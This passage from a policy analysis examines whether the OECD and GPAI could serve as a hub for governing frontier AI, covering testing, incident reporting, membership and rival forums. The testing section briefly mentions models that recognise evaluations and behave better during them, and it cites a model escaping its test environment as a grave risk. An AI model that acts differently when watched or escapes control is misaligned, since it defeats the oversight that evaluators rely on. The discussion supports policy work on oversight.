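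A common definition of AI determines which products a law can cover, but not what their makers have to do. Lawmakers regulating frontier AI also need a way to separate the most capable models from the rest, and the OECD hasn't given them one. The EU and California laws share a definition of AI that comes from the OECD, but the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, while California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

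### What 80% and 58% mean

The Hiroshima questionnaire could gain force in a similar way if its questions matched those that regulators already ask. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), a guest post on the OECD's site, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of these show strong or partial alignment.

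Because the 58% is a share of the 80%, about 46 of every 100 questions align at least partly with an EU requirement. About 34 concern a subject that EU rules cover but don't align well with them, and the other 20 concern something else. The figure of 46 combines strong and partial matches and doesn't show how many are strong.

Companies can reuse their EU paperwork for the OECD report. But a company can file a good OECD report and still break EU law, which requires more detail and is enforced by a regulator.

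Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, access the models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The OECD has no such powers, and companies report to it voluntarily.

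A national parliament could, without anyone else's consent, pass a clause requiring large developers to file the OECD report each year and making false statements an offence. The OECD's secretariat would still not verify the answers, so a national regulator would have to. A few countries could agree to use the same form.

### Measuring countries without judging them

The OECD's closest equivalent to a peer review for AI is the OECD.AI Index, published in February 2026. OECD.AI's *AI Index* (2026) has five components, one for each of the AI Principles' recommendations to governments. The OECD (2026) combines 28 indicators by converting them to a common scale, estimating missing values, and weighting and adding up the indicators. It plans to update the results every year.

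The Index covers only OECD members for now, though the OECD hopes to add other adherents and GPAI members. It is "not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure in absolute terms how far a country has carried out the Recommendation. It does not involve visits by examiners or give countries a list of things to fix.

A more basic weakness for frontier AI is that the Index's components leave out the principles for those who build and run AI, including those on safety and accountability. A country could score well on research funding, computing power and training courses even if its leading developer released models without testing them for dangerous abilities. The original plan, set out on an older page also called *AI Index*, was to build on all ten principles and inform the 2024 review of the Recommendation. The Index came out almost two years after that review, with a narrower scope.

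It still helps officials see where their country lags in AI skills. To turn it into something like the bribery reviews, members would have to let foreign experts question their regulators and publish the findings, with no right to veto them. The OECD could try this with a few volunteer countries on one subject, such as how governments handle reports of serious incidents.

### Could model tests work like chemical tests?

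The chemicals system is the best precedent for model evaluations. If Britain's AI Security Institute tested a new model for its ability to help make a pathogen, Japan, Canada and Singapore could use the result without testing the model again, provided they trusted the method. The developer would face one round of tests instead of four, and small countries would get evidence they could not produce themselves. As with chemicals, each government could still decide whether the result was acceptable.

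Eleven jurisdictions already have a safety institute or a similar testing body, as Tiedrich notes in the OECD guest post on evaluations. Korea and Singapore have jointly tested AI agents for data leaks. But AI testing still lacks most of what makes the chemicals system work.

| What the chemicals system has | The nearest thing for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Test methods that all participants accept | Joint trials between institutes, and developers' own tests |
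| Common rules on how laboratories work and keep records | Guidance from individual institutes and standards bodies |
| National inspectors, whom the OECD evaluates | Nothing comparable |
| National laws that require safety data | EU duties for the largest general-purpose models; voluntary government testing in the United States |
| A binding decision to accept one another's data | Nothing comparable |

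Chemical companies wanted countries to accept each other's test results because many governments already required tests and repeating them was expensive. The United States, by contrast, tests frontier AI models under voluntary agreements with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A developer that can decline a test has much less reason to lobby for an international system of mutual acceptance.

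Models are also harder to test than chemicals. A solvent's toxicity stays the same from year to year, but a developer can change a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. If the OECD published a test in full, developers could train their models on it, deliberately or not, which would make the score meaningless. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. A test method might therefore be out of date before OECD members agree on it.

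That is a reason to start with rules for testers rather than for tests. American regulators wrote rules on laboratory practice in the 1970s after inspectors found laboratories botching or faking safety studies. Equivalent rules for AI would cover which version of the model the testers used, how much time and access they had, who paid them, whether they kept complete records, and what the developer removed from the report. These rules wouldn't depend on the latest model, so they could last for years. Tiedrich calls for "qualified examiners" and suggests borrowing from the assurance practices of financial services, but somebody would have to define the qualification and then inspect the people who hold it. The OECD already evaluates inspectors of chemical laboratories, so it knows how to oversee inspections.

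A serious danger of mutual acceptance is that a developer can go to the most lenient tester, because every country has to accept every other country's results. For chemicals, the OECD limits this danger by evaluating national inspectors. With frontier AI, a government might be tempted to go easy on a company it regards as a national champion, so the evaluators would need the right to report such leniency publicly.

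### Could incident reports work like bank reports?

For incident reporting, the Financial Action Task Force offers a better model. Banks send reports of suspicious payments confidentially to a national authority. The Task Force's examiners check that the country has a working authority, that banks report to it, and that investigators use what they receive. They can do this without reading each report. An AI version would leave the confidential details with national authorities and let an international body check whether those authorities do their job.

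Most of the national systems don't exist yet. The EU makes reporting serious incidents mandatory, but Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that although a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was reportable, future ones may not be. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as serious, which the OECD's definitions leave to each country, and find examiners who understand both the technology and the law.

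The grey list would be the hardest part to copy. It works on countries that depend on foreign banks more than those banks depend on them. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and customers elsewhere are unlikely to give up the best models because an OECD committee criticised American incident reporting. A more realistic aim is a public review that the country under review cannot veto, as in the bribery system.

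### What the tax dispute means for AI

The tax rules suggest another way to deal with a country that stays out. If a developer's home government didn't require a safety test, the countries where the developer sells its model could require one. The EU already applies its AI rules to foreign developers that sell there. Washington may threaten retaliation against such rules and win an exemption, as it did in the tax dispute, but that dispute also suggests which rules might survive. The G7 countries gave up rules that let one country tax an American group's profits in another, but kept taxes on profits earned within their own borders. By analogy, a country should find it easier to defend a rule about models on sale there than one about how an American company trains its models in Texas.

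Some of the gravest risks, such as a model escaping its test environment or a foreign intelligence service stealing its weights, can arise before the model is on sale. Rules on market access would address these cases only indirectly, for instance by making future sales conditional on how the developer runs its laboratory. Such a condition would be close to the kind of rule that the US government fought on tax.

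In the other three cases, the United States had bound its own companies first. It banned foreign bribery in 1977, issued its rules for laboratories in 1978 and made money laundering a crime in 1986, and then had good reason to want foreign competitors to follow similar rules. On tax, it never adopted the common rate and ended up with an exemption. Four cases can't prove much, and other governments had their own reasons to act. But the pattern suggests that an American law requiring tests or incident reports from frontier developers would do more to bring about a binding OECD standard than further drafting at the OECD, because American companies would then want their competitors to face the same duties.

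## Bringing in other countries: membership, outreach and rival forums

An American law on frontier AI would not bind developers in China, and it would give no say to the many countries that use the most capable models without building any. A hub for governing frontier AI needs to include both China and these countries. GPAI has admitted some of these countries, but China is still not a member.

### Who belongs

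GPAI's members are the European Union and 46 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and the OECD's membership list shows no newer members.

How much of the world this covers depends on what one counts.

| Measure | GPAI's share |
|---|---|
| UN member states | 46 of 193, or 24% |
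| African countries | 1 of 54 |
| Countries in the G20 | 15 of 19 |
| World population | About 39% |
| World population if India left | About 21% |
| Nine leading Western AI developers | 9 of 9 |
| The same nine and four leading Chinese ones | 9 of 13, or 69% |

The population shares use UN estimates for 2025. The nine Western developers, from Anthropic to xAI, are the same ones compared earlier on their Hiroshima reporting. The four Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Including more Chinese companies would lower GPAI's share, but the table also counts all developers equally, which understates GPAI's position because the strongest models are American.

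India's membership greatly increases the population GPAI covers, because India has slightly more people than the 38 OECD countries combined. Senegal is the only African member, which supports the view that GPAI is a rich countries' club, but GPAI can also be seen as including nearly every country that matters for frontier AI, given where the leading developers are based.

China is the most important country missing from GPAI by any of these measures. Of the ten most populous countries, GPAI also lacks Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates are missing too, and the UAE trains its own models and is building very large data centres. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it isn't a UN member, and admitting it would probably end any chance of Chinese membership. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania have no seats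 of their own, though the EU's seat represents them indirectly.

### How a country joins

The OECD lists three conditions, which a country has to keep meeting after it joins:

1. It adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI.
2. It plays an active part in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", both at home and internationally.
3. It can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to GPAI's work.

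A government that wants to join writes to the secretariat, which does an initial review and may invite it to fill in an application form. Existing members receive the form exactly as the applicant submitted it and decide by consensus, with no fixed deadline. The country may attend meetings while it waits. A country that joins pays a yearly fee of about €20,000.

Almost any government can easily afford the fee. The third condition may be harder for a small, poor country whose few AI specialists have moved abroad. But the main obstacle is the consensus requirement, which lets any member keep out a rival. The United States could block China, and India could block Pakistan, without proving that the applicant had failed a condition.

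GPAI seems to apply the first condition more strictly to newcomers than to older members. About nine countries outside the OECD adhere to the Recommendation, and two of them, Peru and Romania, are not in GPAI. So at most seven of GPAI's eight non-OECD members adhere, and at least one has probably never formally accepted the principles on which GPAI bases its work. India, a founding member, is the most likely one. It endorsed the similar G20 principles in 2019, so the gap matters little in practice, but an applicant that GPAI turned away for not adhering could fairly complain.

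### Saudi Arabia and the human-rights condition

Saudi Arabia met the first condition by adhering to the Recommendation in 2025. It is much less clear how it met the second. In 2022 a Saudi appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over posts on Twitter. Courts later shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. AI systems that search social media for dissent would make such prosecutions easier, so the country's record is relevant to AI policy.

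The OECD's summary of the New Delhi meeting does not describe how members judged the application. Ministers welcomed Saudi Arabia and Malta as a sign of GPAI's momentum and called growth "on the basis of shared values" an important aim.

Members may have read the condition narrowly, as covering only what a government does about AI, and accepted Saudi Arabia's published national principles on AI ethics as enough. Or they may have wanted a country investing so heavily in computing power as a member, whatever its record. No member used its veto, not even the European governments that often criticise Riyadh. The human-rights condition therefore depends on political judgement rather than a fixed test, and it can't by itself explain why China is absent.

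Including countries that aren't democracies is mostly an advantage for a hub. Rules for frontier AI need to reach the places with large data centres, and few people would refuse to discuss nuclear safety with a country because of how it treats dissidents. But GPAI's supporters often defend its limited membership on the grounds that like-minded democracies can agree quickly, and each undemocratic member weakens that argument.

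### What countries outside GPAI can get

A government that can't or doesn't want to join GPAI can take part in other ways.

| Way of taking part | Who | What a country gets | Vote in GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of GPAI | 46 countries and the EU | A say over the work programme, reports and new members | Yes |
| Adherence to the AI Principles alone | Peru, Romania and possibly a few others | The right for its companies to file Hiroshima reports | No |
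| Hiroshima Friends Group | 69 countries and the EU, many of them also in GPAI | Meetings, joint plans and contact with companies | No |
| AI Policy Toolkit | Any interested government | Help with its own AI policy | No |

The Friends Group is the largest of these. Japan's prime minister announced it with about 49 countries and regions in May 2024, at an event alongside an OECD ministerial meeting, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. It had 57 countries and one region in October 2025, and Bogen and colleagues gave the same figure in January 2026. It then grew quickly, to 66 countries and regions in March and 69 countries plus the EU in August, the latest count in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Even if every GPAI country belongs to the group, at least 23 of its members must come from outside GPAI. They include Kenya,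 Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

Membership commits a government to very little. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries that support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima Process, and the group's 2026 action plan consists of voluntary steps for the following year. Companies and international organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which started with 16 members in February 2025, according to CAIDP, and had 52 by October 2026, including the OECD. The G7 still decides what the code of conduct and the questionnaire contain.

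Joining the Friends Group also doesn't entitle a country's companies to file Hiroshima reports, though that would probably be most useful for frontier AI. An Emirati developer therefore can't report on a code that its own government publicly supports unless the Emirates also adheres to the Recommendation. The G7 could fix this by opening the questionnaire to companies from every Friends Group country.

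The AI Policy Toolkit helps officials map their country's existing AI policies, choose priorities and find examples from abroad. *From dialogue to delivery*, a November 2026 post by OECD staff that gives their own views, describes their work on the toolkit with Southeast Asian governments. At workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026, part of a programme that Japan and the United Kingdom support, officials asked how the toolkit could help them coordinate ministries and fit policies to their own conditions. They wanted to know which steps to take first as well as where the gaps were.

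Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in GPAI, so for its neighbours the toolkit may be the most practical thing the OECD offers. It gives them no influence over a developer in California and no warning about the developer's next model. It could still help indirectly if it leads a government to set up an office responsible for AI, because without one the government has nobody to receive such a warning or act on it.

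### Can a body of mostly rich countries speak for the world?

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD AI Principles and a declaration by GPAI's ministers. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them, while 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, took part in none. Nearly all of the 118 were in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean.

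This count raises a partly moral objection to the OECD. If a frontier model helps criminals attack banks in Ghana, Ghanaians suffer the consequences of safeguards that other countries decided on. People who live with a risk should have some say in how much of it is acceptable, and the OECD has never consulted most of them.

The objection is also practical. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it and may look for another forum, as many developing countries did over tax. A rich-country body may also choose the wrong priorities. GPAI's members can assume working banks, hospitals and cyber defences, while a country without them might want stricter limits on releasing models that are good at hacking.

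Brookings replies that small, like-minded groups agree sooner and that their rules then spread. It cautioned the UN that speed and capacity matter as well as inclusivity when designing an institution, and argued that a body can become more inclusive over time. It considered the merged GPAI diverse enough to avoid being called exclusive and small enough to get things done.

The record supports the claim about speed. The OECD adopted its Principles eight months after its expert group first met. The UN advisory body made its recommendation in September 2024, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and governments planned its first meeting for July 2026, almost two years after the recommendation. But a small membership doesn't guarantee speed. OECD members and their partners took two years to agree on a voluntary form for describing incidents.

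The claim that OECD standards spread to other countries is weaker. The G20's endorsement in 2019 brought in China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but committed them only to broad values. Formal adherence to the OECD's own text has grown only from 42 countries in 2019 to about 48 adherents now, including the EU. The Hiroshima code is more specific, but governments outside the G7 have so far supported it mainly by joining a group that carries no commitments.

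GPAI has also been slow to become more inclusive. It grew from 15 members to 29 in its first four years, which Brookings rightly called a diplomatic achievement. The merger then brought in the rest of the OECD's members, most of them European. Since July 2024, only two countries have joined by applying.

The UN's count has weaknesses too. It treats a G7 statement, which outsiders could not have signed, the same as principles that are open to other countries. It also predates most of the Friends Group's growth. Taking part in a declaration is a poor measure of influence, since a country can sign one without changing its text.

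The critics are right that GPAI can't claim to speak for the world, but China's absence may be a more serious problem for governing frontier AI. A group of 46 could reasonably write the first version of a rule on testing or incidents and invite others to improve it, provided that the countries with the leading developers took part. Such a rule might be unfair to the 147 UN members left out, but China's absence alone is reason to doubt that it would work, because American developers will argue that they can't afford a costly safeguard that their Chinese competitors can ignore.

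### Rival forums at the end of 2026

Governments that want to discuss frontier AI now have a wide choice of places to do it.

| Forum | Who takes part | Includes the United States | Includes China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | As a UN member, though Washington rejects global governance of AI | Yes |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes | Yes |
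| Paris Call | Nine governments, with companies and civil society groups | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 founding countries | No | Yes |
| US–China talks | Two countries | Yes | Yes |

The G7 gives the OECD the clearest role. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier models, and the OECD was the only international organisation that took part. 春夏冬 reports that the French chair's statement recommended drawing on existing work and named the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, the Hiroshima reporting framework, the international network of AI testing institutes and several standards bodies.

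But the statement raised the possibility of a separate high-level group within the G7 to coordinate the response to a serious, fast-moving incident. Responsibility for the subject is currently split among officials for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The ministers haven't decided to create the group, but the idea suggests that they see the OECD as a source of evidence and a place to collect reports, and want governments to keep control of crisis management.

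The Paris Call, which French president Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, covers much of what a hub would do. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for non-sensitive test findings, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories on the first day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

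The declaration credits the Hiroshima Process with some of the groundwork and recognises a role for the network of testing institutes in making results comparable, but it never mentions the OECD. This is odd because the signatories want to "align on incident classification", and the OECD already has agreed definitions and a common form. Seven of the nine governments belong to GPAI, so they could easily give the OECD this job. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French safety organisation, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. The same is true of nearly everything the OECD has done on AI, so its involvement would make the Call better organised but no more binding.

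At the UN, the OECD is one adviser among many, but its definitions would be an obvious starting point for any common text. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. If governments seriously tried to meet it, they would have little time to write their own definitions, and the OECD might have more influence than its formal role suggests.

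The G20 is perhaps the OECD's most promising route, because it already worked once, with the 2019 principles. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants international agreement on safeguards before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a Manchester Compact covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The OECD has done preparatory work on all three. But independent checks would impose real costs on developers, which the 2019 principles did not, and both the United States and China would have to agree to them.

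Some governments would rather have a new organisation. In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for steps to keep AI under human control, including exploring an international body that would set and enforce standards (Pajhwok Afghan News, *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI*, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an international AI safety organisation with G7 counterparts, according to Karadeglija's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada co-founded GPAI and has funded one of its expert centres for years, so its interest in another body fairly strongly suggests that it doesn't expect GPAI to do this job. The OECD could still house a new organisation, as it houses the Financial Action Task Force, and lend it staff and meeting rooms without requiring it to have the same members as the OECD.

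### China's own organisation and its talks with Washington

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The organisation started with nearly twice as many members as GPAI had in 2020. GPAI now has one African member.

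Brazil and Serbia belong to both bodies, and Serbia had co-chaired GPAI only the year before. They evidently don't feel they have to choose. Countries that belong to both could carry ideas between them, for example by proposing that the Chinese organisation adopt the OECD's incident definitions. It isn't clear yet what the Chinese organisation will do, and nothing in its announced plans involves the OECD. If it concentrates on training officials and sharing technology, it will compete mainly with the toolkit. If it starts writing standards for advanced models, developing countries may have to choose between the two sets.

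China has little reason to seek a place in GPAI. According to Brookings, the United States joined in 2020 partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, and a Chinese application would now need the consent of Washington and every other member. But Beijing does take part in some OECD-based work, such as the tax framework and the Financial Action Task Force. China is therefore more likely to join a separate body hosted by the OECD than to join GPAI, though even that is not likely in the next few years.

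The United States and China have meanwhile started to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

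Neither the United States nor China has announced any role for the OECD in their talks on AI. For the gravest risks, these talks may matter more than all the larger forums, since an agreement between the two countries could cover nearly every frontier developer. But the talks exclude all other countries. If China told the United States about a model that had escaped its developer's control, Indonesia and Spain would learn of it only if one of the two governments chose to share the information. A hub could relay such warnings, but only if both governments trusted it with the information.

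### How the US government treats the OECD's work

The current US government is hostile to global governance of AI in general. Michael Kratsios, who had defended American entry into GPAI in 2020, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The White House had not softened its position by October, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026).

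The United States has been much friendlier to the OECD. It remains a member of GPAI, and in May 2026 it joined the other G7 governments in praising the revised Hiroshima questionnaire. Their ministerial declaration (G7, 2026) called the questionnaire a key platform for making approaches to AI risk more coherent, credited the OECD's support "through the Global Partnership on AI", and welcomed more developing countries into the Friends Group. Ministers also promised a "pro-innovation approach" to risk and wrote about "secure" AI far more often than about safe AI.

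The United States most likely supports the OECD's AI work because the work is voluntary and the United States can veto most of it. The same government threatened retaliation when OECD tax rules began to cost American companies money. Its support for the questionnaire consists of a few friendly sentences in a joint declaration, which are weak evidence of how it would react if the OECD wanted to check developers' answers or publish a critical review of American policy.

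The United States is also building its own coalition. It leads Pax Silica, an alliance on AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security. According to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), the alliance had 24 member countries in June 2026, and 35 countries had signed a joint statement on the opportunities of AI. Its projects include a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that G7 leaders, at their Evian summit in June, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

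The OECD has nothing comparable to offer. A government with few AI officials may well prefer to send them to a forum that offers money, chips or early access to the best models, rather than one that offers a vote on a work programme. These incentives also let Washington reward countries that share its view of regulation.

American influence over the Hiroshima questionnaire will grow in 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency from France. American officials will then chair the discussions on whether to add harder questions for frontier developers, most of which are American companies.
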